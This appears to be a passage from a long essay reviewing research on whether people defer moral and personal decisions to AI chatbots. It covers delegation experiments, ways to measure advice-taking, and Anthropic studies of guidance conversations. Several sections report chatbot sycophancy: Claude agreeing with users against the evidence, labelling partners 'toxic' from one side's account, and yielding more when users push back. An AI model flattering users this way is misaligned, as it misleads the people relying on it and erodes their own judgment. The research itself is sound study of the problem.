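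People who delegated also felt less responsible, by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale, and the difference was larger when they delegated to the AI. Delegating may not have caused this, because people who felt less responsible to begin with may have been readier to delegate. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said that it would make a better decision. Only 19% said that they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 44% of those who delegated to a person. Hüholt and Szech interpret the claim about better decisions as an excuse, but some participants may have believed it.

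Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), used a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another who has no say. Each participant had $10 to divide and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Using ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% chose it anyway, and they gave away significantly less money. In a control condition, the researchers replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program to separate the effect of involving an AI from the effect of not dealing with the recipient directly.

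Tontrup and Sprigman found that prosocial participants, who would normally give more, were more likely to involve ChatGPT, so a preference for it among selfish people does not explain its use. Participants who thought ChatGPT bore more of the responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to involve it. Yang could say that these people were mistaken, since ChatGPT cannot be responsible for anything. That would not help his prediction, because people act on what they believe about responsibility, and believing they have passed it on can relieve them just as well when the belief is false.

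*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of 13 experiments on whether delegation makes people more dishonest. In the first ones, participants reported the results of ten private die rolls and received one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to write explicit rules telling a machine what to report for each roll, about 75% were honest. This fell to about 50% when they chose an example dataset to train the machine on, and to about 15% when they only set a dial somewhere between maximizing accuracy and maximizing profit. People seem much more willing to cheat when they don't have to tell the machine explicitly to misreport.

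This is evidence that delegation loosens people's sense of responsibility, but it is less clear that people delegate for that reason. In one version of the experiment, Köbis and colleagues let 801 participants choose between delegating and reporting the die rolls themselves. They had predicted that more people would delegate when offered the dial or the training data, which make it easier to disclaim responsibility. About half delegated, whichever method was offered. In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. In the die-roll task, they did not request significantly more cheating from machines than from people. Afterward, 74% said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

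Most participants in these three sets of experiments were not deferring in the strict sense. Someone who sets a dial to maximize profit knows roughly what she wants, and the person dividing $10 with ChatGPT's help was mainly delegating the transfer. The donors in Karlsruhe came closer to deferring, especially those who thought the AI would choose better. All of the decisions were also one-off choices involving small sums, and participants would never have to explain themselves to a victim or an employer. Yang could reasonably say that people are much more answerable for their decisions in real life.

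Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested something closer to that. They asked 93 participants, mostly psychology students, to play recruiters and pick five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that scored the applicants automatically. The scores for each job contained three planted errors, which participants could find only by opening the applicants' files. The researchers told one group that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and required them to verify the scores, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. This group reported feeling more responsible than a control group given only basic information, but they did not check the files more thoroughly. Participants who had been warned that such systems make errors did check more thoroughly.

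This is one small study of students, and Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier flight-simulation research in which making people responsible for their performance did lead them to check an automated system more. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots did not significantly change their performance, which seemed to depend instead on whether they had come to feel accountable themselves. So responsibility may keep some people engaged, but Yang's argument requires it to do so reliably.

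His prediction that deference will be limited could still be right for other reasons. More than 70% of the participants in Karlsruhe made the donation decision themselves, and about 65% of those in the dictator game did not use ChatGPT. People may keep decisions because they enjoy making them or distrust AI. If so, they might give them up as AI improves.

### Yang's answers to three objections

Yang considers whether people might become passive even though they know better. In an example he takes from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, someone comes home tired and knows that a walk would refresh him, but stays in his easy chair with the television and a beer. People might likewise accept a machine's moral recommendations because it is easier. Yang replies that little is at stake in the choice to skip a walk, but moral decisions often matter a great deal, so people have strong incentives to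 stay active.

But the man in the chair already knows he has a good reason to go for a walk, and he still does not go. A stronger reason might not change that, since people also put off seeing doctors about worrying symptoms. Small amounts of effort can matter too. In the experiment in *Bias in the Loop*, participants checked suggestions from an AI, and some had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged a mistake. Those participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than the others. Many of the everyday decisions that Eisikovits and Feldman care about, such as how much to give the charity caller, also have low stakes.

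Another objection is that practical wisdom needs constant practice. Yang wants artificial moral agents to act as advisers and take over routine work so people can concentrate on harder questions. In his example, a machine would help a hospital committee allocate organs by compiling the medical data, flagging inconsistencies in the records and finding similar past cases. The committee would then decide how to weigh length of life against quality of life. But a committee member who has read hundreds of patient files may notice something about the next patient that a summary leaves out.

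Yang accepts that routine practice has value. He says schools and regulators should keep children from relying too much on such machines. He thinks adults can be trusted to stay engaged because they are responsible, and can always go back to doing the work themselves if they feel out of practice. This concedes a lot to Eisikovits and Feldman, because it means responsibility alone will not protect people who are still learning, including new doctors and civil servants as well as children. Experienced adults would need judgment to notice that their own judgment was getting worse.

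The last objection is that people cannot engage with a machine's reasoning if they cannot see it. Yang answers that chatbots can already explain their reasoning when asked, and that people need to understand only what is relevant to their decision, not every computation. This seems right but incomplete. We consider a friend's advice without inspecting her brain, but a machine can give a persuasive explanation that does not match how it reached its answer. The experiments in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) also suggest that people follow ChatGPT's moral advice whether or not it gives reasons.

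The explanations matter to Yang because he thinks people will learn most when they disagree with the machine. Since they are responsible, they will have to study its reasoning and either correct their own view or find the machine's mistake. Tsai and a co-author, Hsiu-lin Ku, argue that people can preserve their judgment by heeding AI, and Yang presents his view as going further because he thinks people could improve their judgment.

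Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, offers some evidence that people want to know a machine's reasons. In two online experiments, with 393 and 492 participants, people decided what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident that endangered either pedestrians or only property, and then saw what an AI had decided. When offered an explanation of the AI's decision, between 85% and 88% opened it, whichever kind of accident they had seen. In the first experiment, people seemed to avoid the explanation when the AI disagreed with them about a moral case, but this finding rested on only 50 people. The pattern disappeared in the second experiment, which had a more even balance of agreement and disagreement. There, about 87% of those who disagreed with the AI about a moral case opened the explanation, compared with 85% of those who agreed. People who were keener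 to defend their own view were less likely to open it.

These results are encouraging for Yang, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The explanation was free, and participants had to wait a minute and a half whether they opened it or not. They had also made their own decision before seeing the AI's. Someone who asks a chatbot what to do before forming a view has nothing to compare with its answer, so she may never find out that she would have disagreed.

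## How to tell deference from taking advice, and how to measure it

The accountant's colleague could not tell whether she had deferred to the chatbot or taken its advice, and a researcher watching her would have the same trouble. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski adapts two marks of believing something on authority from Joseph Raz's work on legal and political authority. The first is pre-emption, which means that the fact that the authority believes something replaces the person's own reasons on the question rather than adding to them. The second is content-independence, which means that if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe that instead.

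Zagzebski is describing the kind of reason an authority gives people, so the test of deference is whether someone treats an adviser's word as that kind of reason. Before the accountant asked the chatbot, she worried that a warning would give her colleague time to alter his records. If she deferred, that worry no longer affected her decision, and she would have gone straight to the compliance office if the chatbot had said so. If the chatbot instead convinced her by pointing out that he might have misunderstood the rules, she would still worry about the records but think the risk worth taking. She would reconsider if she learned that someone had already explained the rules to him.

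Content-independence alone can be a misleading sign of deference, because chatbots give arguments as well as recommendations. If this one had favored the compliance office, it would have given her different arguments, and she might have found those convincing too. She would then have believed the opposite without deferring in either case. To isolate deference, one has to imagine that the verdict changes while the arguments stay the same, or that the chatbot withdraws its advice the next day. After the withdrawal, she would still have her reason for speaking to him first if the arguments had persuaded her, but not if she had deferred.

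Agreement with a verdict also doesn't show a person's reasons for it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) wrote AI replies to everyday dilemmas that varied the recommendation and the reasons separately. One reply told a parent to turn down a promotion to be present for the children, and another gave the same advice because it would leave the parent free for a bigger offer later. A parent who read only the career argument and turned the promotion down might still have done it for the children. Park and colleagues were studying which advisers people prefer, but the same design could help detect deference. If people took the recommended option whatever reasons came with it, those reasons probably had little effect on their choice.

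### How far people move toward advice

Psychologists usually study advice with numbers. In the version that *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making* describes, participants looked at pictures of 12 jars and estimated how many coins each held. They then saw each jar again, along with their first estimate and a piece of advice from an unnamed source, and made a second estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

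weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who first guesses 40, sees advice of 80 and settles on 60 has moved 20 of the 40 coins, which gives a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1, but people can also move away from the advice or past it. Some researchers therefore use a normalized version, which divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. With a first guess of 40 and advice of 80, the two compare as follows:

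| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Normalized version |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The normalized version stays between 0 and 1, but it treats the person who moved away to 30 as relying slightly on the advice. Other researchers keep the original formula and cut off values below 0 and above 1. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, warn that this can distort the average. The original formula is also undefined when the advice matches the first guess, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that it becomes unstable when the two are close. For example, someone who goes from 78 to 84 on advice of 80 gets a weight of 3.

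A weight of 0.5 can be sensible. If the jar holds 65 coins, the first guess of 40 is 25 too low and the advice of 80 is 15 too high, but their average is only 5 too low. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) explains that averaging usually improves accuracy when the estimates are independent and the advice is well-intentioned. In the 129 datasets it pooled, people moved between about a third and a half of the way toward the advice, depending on how good the adviser sounded. They may be cautious because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's, an explanation that *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* discusses. Chatbots usually give reasons, so people may weigh their advice more heavily than they would a bare number.

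These experiments rule out persuasion by argument, since the participants get none. Someone who moves from 40 to 60 after advice of 80 would presumably have moved down if the advice had been 20, so the advice appears to be content-independent. But her own guess still counts for half, so the advice has not pre-empted it. A weight of 1 looks more like deference, although she may have counted the coins again and decided that 80 was right. Even irrelevant numbers can shift people's estimates toward them, an effect called anchoring, so someone could move toward the advice without trusting the adviser at all.

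An average weight can also hide deference. If half of the participants adopt the advice completely and the other half ignore it, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone had moved halfway toward the advice.

### Changed decisions and wrong advice

Most moral decisions are choices between actions, so researchers can't measure how far someone's answer moves toward the advice. They can instead use the switch rate, which is the share of people initially disagreeing with the AI who then change their decision to match it. Suppose 200 people decide whether to report a colleague, and the AI then advises all of them to report. If 120 had already decided to report and 20 of the other 80 change their minds, the switch rate is 25%. Afterward, 70% of the group agree with the AI, but 120 of those 140 people agreed before they saw its advice. Some of the 20 might also have changed their minds just by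 thinking again. If 8 of 80 similar people switch without any advice, the advice accounts for about 12 of the 20 switches, or 15% of those who disagreed.

Simple agreement is an especially misleading measure of deference to chatbots because of sycophancy, their tendency to agree with users when they should not. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) finds that AI advice slants toward the user's own view, so a user and a chatbot may agree because the chatbot's advice followed the user's view.

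The switch rate can be measured without a correct answer, as *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out, so it suits moral questions. But a switch need not be deference. In that paper's experiment, participants decided whether to approve a budget that an expert had recommended, then talked to an AI assistant that argued the budget was too high. The researchers counted a switch to rejection as following the assistant's advice, but the assistant had not recommended a decision that participants could defer to. Measuring the switch rate also requires people to decide before they see the advice, so it may understate deference among people who normally ask a chatbot before forming a view.

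When a question has a correct answer, researchers usually test for overreliance by measuring how often people follow wrong advice. Suppose 100 people get wrong advice on a yes-or-no question and 40 end up giving the wrong answer. If 25 of them had given that answer before they saw the advice, the advice overturned only 15 of the 75 correct judgments, or 20%. Rosbach and colleagues call these overturned judgments "negative consultations" and found a rate of about 7% among 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumor cells in images with an AI's help.

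Following wrong advice suggests that a person did not check it, but they may have considered it and been persuaded by the argument that came with it. Counting how often people follow wrong advice also misses the times they defer to advice that is right. If an AI is right 95 times out of 100 and someone always adopts its answer, she defers 100 times but makes only five mistakes. Eisikovits and Feldman's concern applies to all 100 decisions, since she gets no practice from any of them.

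Finding moral questions with an answer key is harder. One option is to write them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which each everyday decision had one option designed to be best and three designed to be worse. For emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend, the worse options included avoidance and self-blame. This method works if readers agree with the designers about which option is best, which they probably would here, though they would be less likely to agree about the accountant.

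### Choosing the recommendation by coin toss

Researchers can measure deference without a correct answer or a first decision to compare against if they choose the AI's recommendation at random. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 analysts, who used an AI agent to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to make several choices that each had two defensible answers, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A coin toss decided which answer each analyst's agent would favor, and the analysts did not know this.

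Half of the people who pay no attention to a recommendation will match it by luck. Let *s* be the share of people who would choose whichever option the AI favored, and suppose everyone else would make the same choice either way. The share *f* who choose the favored option is then

*f* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, so *s* = 2*f* − 1.

If 70 people out of 100 choose the favored option, 40 were swayed, and 30 of the other 60 matched the coin by chance. This holds even if the two options aren't equally popular. If 90% of the unswayed people prefer to report the colleague, half of them still match the coin, because it favors reporting only half the time. In Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial, 86% of people chose the favored option (*f*), so 72% were swayed (*s*).

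The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The coin is fair, and nothing about the person or the case affects it.
- Nobody deliberately does the opposite of what the AI recommends. If 10% do, 2*f* − 1 gives the share swayed minus that 10%, so a result of 40% would mean that 50% were swayed.
- The AI actually favors the option that the coin picked. Herdagdelen and colleagues' agent was allowed to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). Any such changes would probably make its influence look smaller than it was.
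- Each person makes one decision. The analysts made four analytical choices each, so 72% is a share of decisions, and it could come from a few independent analysts and many compliant ones or from analysts who all followed the agent most of the time.

The sample also has to be large enough, because any error in *f* doubles in *s*. If 50 people make one decision each and 70% follow the coin, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points for *f* and 25 points for *s*, so the share swayed could be from about 15% to 65%.

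"Swayed" here means that a person's choice depended on the recommendation, not that she would have chosen differently without the AI. For about half of the 40 people swayed in the example, the coin happened to select the option they would have picked on their own, so the AI changed about 20 decisions out of 100.

Being swayed does not have to involve deference, either. The agent in the trial made the best honest case it could for its side, and Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along". Afterward, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices. Someone convinced by the arguments would do that, but so would someone who had deferred and then needed an explanation. A follow-up trial could give some analysts only the recommendation and others only the arguments. The experiments on ChatGPT's moral advice mentioned earlier made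 part of this comparison by varying whether the advice came with reasons.

Being persuaded by an AI agent is less worrying for practical wisdom than deferring to it, because a persuaded analyst has at least weighed some reasons. But practical wisdom includes seeing what matters in a situation, and an analyst who considers only the points her agent raises has left much of that to the agent.

### What each kind of study can show

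In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) define delegation, which is close to deference, as adopting an AI's recommendation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. They find that most studies record people's intentions, willingness, adoption or self-reported use, and seldom observe people relying on AI in consequential decisions. They conclude that there is not enough evidence to say how widespread such delegation is, which weakens both Danaher's prediction that there will be a lot of it in private life and Yang's prediction that there will be little.

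Surveys can reach a representative sample, including people who never use chatbots, and can ask about private decisions that leave no record, but people may not know what influenced them. The Transmitter describes a study in which researchers gave real estate agents and undergraduates listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the agents' valuations as much as the students', but the students admitted it while the agents largely denied it. Similarly, only 15% of Herdagdelen and colleagues' analysts mentioned the AI when they explained their choices. Surveys therefore probably miss a good deal of deference, although some people may exaggerate how much they rely on AI.

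Chat logs record an enormous number of people's actual questions without relying on their memory, and they show whether a user argued with the answer or asked the chatbot to decide. But they seldom show what the user thought beforehand, and they have no comparison group. Outside researchers also have trouble checking the results because AI companies hold the data. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, calls sharing such data largely unprecedented.

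Laboratory experiments can establish that advice caused a decision, because researchers control who gets which advice. Researchers can also vary one thing at a time, such as whether the AI gives reasons. But these experiments cannot show how often people would ask for advice in ordinary life, because the researchers supply it. Much of the older research did not use advice in the ordinary sense. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* points out that most of the opinions in these studies were not offered to help anyone decide. Some experiments also record only what people say they would do. Park and colleagues, for example, asked participants which advisers they would allow to act for them in hypothetical tasks.

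In a field trial, a hospital could give an AI adviser to a random half of its wards and compare the two halves' decisions over a year. This would come closest to measuring what matters, but it couldn't separate the effects of consulting, heeding, deferring and delegating unless the researchers also randomized the recommendations. They could do that ethically only where both options were acceptable, which excludes many of the moral decisions people most want to know about. Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial falls between a laboratory experiment and a field trial, because the analysts were professionals doing realistic work, but no real farmers depended on the result.

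### Errors in counting

The easiest way to overstate how often people defer to AI is to count every question they ask it as deference. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband may want to hear the arguments, or to see whether the answer relieves or disappoints her. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno similarly say that asking for background information is not necessarily delegation.

The share of conversations that involve deference can overstate or understate the share of people who defer, because one person can have many conversations. Anthropic's analysis of its programming agent, Claude Code, for example, covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Suppose that 500 people have 1,000 conversations with a chatbot, and in 100 of these the user asks it to make a moral decision. Those requests make up 10% of the conversations, but they could come from 100 different people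 (20% of users) or from five people who each made 20 (1%). In the second case, the critics' argument would apply mainly to those five.

The share of conversations in which a person defers to a chatbot also doesn't measure the share of their decisions in which they defer. Someone who makes 20 moral decisions in a week and takes one to a chatbot could defer in all of their moral conversations with it and still make 95% of their moral decisions without it.

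Logs also miss decisions people make after the chat ends. The accountant might tell the chatbot that she will speak to her colleague, then call her sister and go to the compliance office instead. The log would seem to show deference that never happened. Or she might argue with the chatbot, close the window undecided, and do what it said the next morning because she is tired of thinking about it. Researchers could ask her a week later what she did and why. Her firm might have a record of whether she reported her colleague, but the researchers would have to take her word for her reasons.

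## How often people hand personal and moral decisions to chatbots

People usually have to ask a chatbot what to do before they can defer to it, and chat logs record those requests well. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found such requests in about 6% of conversations (37,657 of roughly 639,000). The sample was drawn from a million random conversations from March and April 2026, keeping one per user. An automatic classifier counted conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives, with questions like "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?", and excluded requests for objective information or for opinions on general topics.

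This is too broad to be a count of deference, since people can ask what to do without deferring. It also misses people who hand over something important without asking what they should do, such as someone who tells Claude to write a message breaking up with her boyfriend.

Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Some questions were high-stakes, such as those about immigration, infant care, medication doses and credit card debt. In many of these cases the user mainly lacks expert knowledge. A father who asks how much medicine to give his baby loses no more practice in judgment than he would by phoning a pharmacist. Someone deciding whether to take a job in another city while her mother is ill is much closer to what the critics worry about, but both kinds of question can fall under the same heading.

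Ethics was one of the researchers' nine domains, but Anthropic's post gives no figure for it. *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* (Dogra, 2026) lists the categories in Anthropic's chart, which include consumer questions instead of ethics, and an "other" category with 2%. If the ethics conversations were counted as "other", there were at most about 750 of them, or one for every 850 users in the sample.

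The researchers filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, so even an exact figure would leave out most moral decisions. The accountant's question about her colleague would probably count as a career question, and one about moving a parent into a nursing home might count as a health question.

### Signs of deference in requests for guidance

People pushed back against Claude in 21% of the conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in the other domains. Those who pushed back were not simply deferring when they objected. The rest may have been deferring, but they may also have agreed for their own reasons or ignored the advice without arguing.

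Claude may also have given them little to disagree with, because it was sycophantic in 9% of all guidance conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It sometimes agreed that a user's partner was at fault after hearing only the user's side, and it helped some users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Sycophancy was twice as common when people pushed back (18%) as when they did not (9%). A user who argues until Claude agrees, then does what she already wanted to do, has followed her own judgment rather than Claude's, although she may feel that she took advice.

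These rates may already be out of date, because Anthropic used the findings to train later models. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test on conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic.

About 22% of people mentioned also consulting family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The true share is probably higher, since people may not mention everyone they consulted. Others told Claude they were using AI because they could not afford or get access to a professional. Asking Claude may have replaced a decision made alone for people who would otherwise have had no advice, while people who would have asked a friend and done what the friend said may have deferred no more than before. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whom people would have asked instead, or whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

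### Handing over value judgments and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure how much of their judgment people give up. They rated about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for disempowerment potential, which is how much a conversation risks distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The belief ratings mostly concern cases where the AI confirms false ideas, while the other two come closer to measuring deference and delegation. Anthropic has published how often each rating level occurred.

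| Level | Value judgments | Frequency | Actions | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | User occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps authority | 1 in 70 | User asks for direction on minor decisions, such as whether to send a message now | 1 in 47 |
| Moderate | User regularly has the AI judge right and wrong, such as whether she is a good person | 1 in 210 | User regularly asks what to do and hands over some significant decisions | 1 in 113 |
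| Severe | User systematically relies on the AI for moral judgment | 1 in 2,100 | User hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Sharma and colleagues' main finding is that severe cases make up fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Including moderate cases raises the figures to about 1 in 190 for value judgments and 1 in 111 for actions.

None of these levels corresponds exactly to deference. If the accountant asks Claude once whether to report her colleague, and reports him because Claude said to, she has clearly deferred. But she does not rely on Claude systematically, so her conversation would not count as severe and might count only as mild. Another user who spends an evening asking Claude for verdicts on her husband, and believes none of them, has not deferred, but her conversation could still count as moderate.

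Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment from deference, which they think can be harmless, as when children defer to their parents. They also say losing a skill is disempowering only if people need it to perceive the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. A person who has GPS is not disempowered in this sense by losing the ability to navigate by the stars. Losing practical wisdom, however, would seem to count as disempowering.

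Sharma and colleagues' standard still differs from Aristotle's, because they ask whether a judgment is true to the user's own values, and he asks whether it is good. If Claude persuaded a miser to be generous against his deepest values, they could count the miser as disempowered, though Aristotle might say he had begun to learn generosity.

### Where people give up the most

The overall rates are low partly because people use Claude for so much technical work. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% in those about health or about society and culture. The chart in Anthropic's online summary gives a higher figure for relationships, about 9.5%. These rates include distorted beliefs, so not all of these people were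 handing over decisions, but the differences between topics show that an average over all conversations is a poor guide to the ones where moral judgment matters most.

Some of the severe cases resemble Danaher's prediction that AI assistants would take over people's private choices. In one group of conversations, users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. They accepted the text with few or no changes and came straight back to ask what to say next. In another group, users asked whether they were wrong or whether their partner loved them. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, and some users appeared to end relationships as a result. A few people who depended on Claude for daily life asked it whether to shower or eat first.

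Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and instructions. They rarely disputed Claude's value judgments, though they objected somewhat more often when it told them what to do. They also tended to come back for guidance on one decision after another, a habit that could deprive someone of practice in making them.

These descriptions are better as illustrations than as evidence of how people typically behave. To protect privacy, Claude summarized groups of similar conversations, and no researcher read the originals. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that such summaries tend toward the most negative interpretation. The instructions for writing them slightly favor descriptions of harmful behavior, and a label may fit the most worrying conversations in a group better than the ordinary ones. A summary can also describe agreement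 with a user as "uncritical sycophancy."

### Regret and approval

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the risk had become real, which they call actualized disempowerment. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600, and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%. Typically, the distorted action was sending a message that Claude had drafted or coached. The users then came back upset, saying that the message hadn't sounded like them or that they should have trusted their intuition.

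The researchers found no actualized cases involving value judgments, but their method was unlikely to find many because it relies on users recognizing the problem and saying so in the same conversation. It would miss someone who adopts Claude's view that her sister is selfish and remains satisfied with that view for years. She would be a better example of deference than someone who regrets sending a text message an hour later and can tell that Claude's judgment was not her own.

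To see whether these patterns were becoming more common, Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. This was partly because people talked more about personal subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. People may have become more willing to hand decisions over, or merely more comfortable telling Claude about their problems. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer users would have left ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample.

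Users gave more thumbs-up ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to conversations in general. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had taken actions they regretted. This counts somewhat against Yang, who expects people to keep deciding for themselves because they will have to answer for the results. Many people seem to like handing a decision over at the time, and any regret comes later. The evidence is limited, though, because users rated whole conversations and might have liked an answer that left the decision to them just as much.

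Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings may reflect a lasting human desire to defer. Chatbots trained to earn such ratings might come to encourage deference. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, using 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers that the model scored highest did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones. That result is less worrying than the users' own ratings, but it also means that the model's scores did little to discourage deference.

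### How accurate the ratings are

A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, leaving 110,233 of the 1.5 million for Claude Opus 4.5 to rate. To check Opus's ratings, one person labeled 50 other conversations for the three kinds of distortion and for four related factors, such as emotional attachment to the AI. Opus's ratings matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time.

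Severe cases are so much rarer than moderate ones that rating errors of one level can greatly change the severe rate. In a million conversations, about 4,760 would have moderate potential for distorted value judgments and about 480 would have severe potential. If a tenth of the moderate cases were really severe, the severe rate would double. For actions, 2% of the moderate cases would be enough to double it. If moderate cases were mistakenly rated severe, the true severe rates could be much lower than the published ones.

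The first step probably matters less. In a test on conversations that users had rated, Haiku wrongly discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential. If it did the same in the main sample, the combined rates should be about 13% higher. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise, and the difference between 1 in 2,100 and, say, 1 in 1,500 is well within the possible error. The much larger gap between software and relationships is harder to explain as misclassification.

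### Do people delegate more than half of their consequential tasks?

In August 2026, Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reported a much higher figure, with more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations involving people delegating consequential tasks. Anthropic had said much the same when it summarized a program that let outside researchers, including groups at Stanford and Oxford, design their own studies of Claude use.

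The 56% figure comes from a Stanford group and covers only conversations that involved a task with clear stakes. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude sort 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 by how hard a mistake would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage it could do. About 34% of the conversations involved no task with clear stakes. Of the rest, 44% were consequential and another 12% were high-stakes, so the two groups together made up about 37% of all conversations. In a separate count, 7.8% of all conversations passed a test for high-stakes tasks, which supports this calculation because 12% of the remaining 66% is 7.9%.

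"Consequential" conversations also need not be personal or moral. The group's examples include a client email that needs careful wording, a guide for new employees and a quarterly report. Conversations about law and finance had the highest stakes on average. Personal health and lifestyle guidance ranked second to last of nine subjects, just ahead of academic coursework.

People who bring Claude a task can still make the decisions themselves. Shao and colleagues found that the user led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations, while Claude worked alone or with minimal human input in 18%. People gave it this much control in 59% of conversations about making presentation slides but only 5% of those about personal medical guidance. They used its output unchanged in 21% of the lowest-stakes tasks and 13% of the highest-stakes ones, and more often they reworked it substantially.

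Shao and colleagues measured what was at stake and who directed the work, but we can't tell from either whose judgment settled the matter. An email to a client can have serious consequences even if the sender made every important judgment in it and used Claude only to improve the wording. These findings are therefore compatible with the low rates in Sharma and colleagues' study.

For the same reason, the 72% figure does not show that people rarely defer. The accountant could lead the conversation by describing her situation, asking several follow-up questions and correcting Claude's misunderstandings, and still report her colleague only because Claude recommended it.

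The results for high-stakes tasks are also ambiguous. People reworked and criticized Claude's output less often than in tasks one level lower in stakes, and more of them asked for explanations (21%, up from 11%). Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. But someone who asks Claude to explain a contract before signing it may be trying to judge it for herself, which requires understanding it.

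The researchers had little opportunity to check Claude's classifications, because privacy rules kept them from reading any of the quarter of a million conversations it classified. For each measure, they compared Claude's answers with their own on ten publicly available conversations. Initial accuracy was 56%, and they revised the instructions until it reached 100%. Because they used those same ten conversations to write the instructions, the perfect agreement is weak evidence of accuracy on the rest.

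The Oxford group was studying how people feel while they use Claude, so its work neither supports nor contradicts the claim about consequential tasks. The group had not published a full account when Anthropic described its early results in August. In those results, people tended to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed with them. The low rates of pushback in the guidance study may therefore partly reflect how seldom Claude said anything that users did not want to hear.

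### Users of other chatbots

All of these studies describe people who use Claude, and Anthropic notes that they are not a representative sample. Users of other chatbots may ask for different things. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares Claude with ChatGPT, using an analysis of ChatGPT use by Chatterji and colleagues (2025). Making decisions ranked very high among the activities people used ChatGPT for, while consulting, advising and teaching ranked high for Claude. This suggests that studies of Claude could underestimate how often people take decisions to chatbots, but the ranking does not separate personal decisions from business ones.

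A representative survey would also cover people who never use a chatbot. To measure how much people defer to chatbots, researchers would have to ask about particular recent decisions, because a question such as "Have you ever asked AI for life advice?" would count someone who asked once out of curiosity the same as someone who asks every night.

### From conversations to people

A rate per conversation can correspond to very different numbers of people. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is severe, and that everyone has 30 conversations a month, or 360 a year. If each conversation carries the same independent risk, the chance that a given user has at least one severe conversation during the year is

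1 − 0.999³⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30.

Even at this low rate, about 30% of users would have at least one severe conversation within a year. About 25% of all users would have exactly one, and 5% would have two or more.

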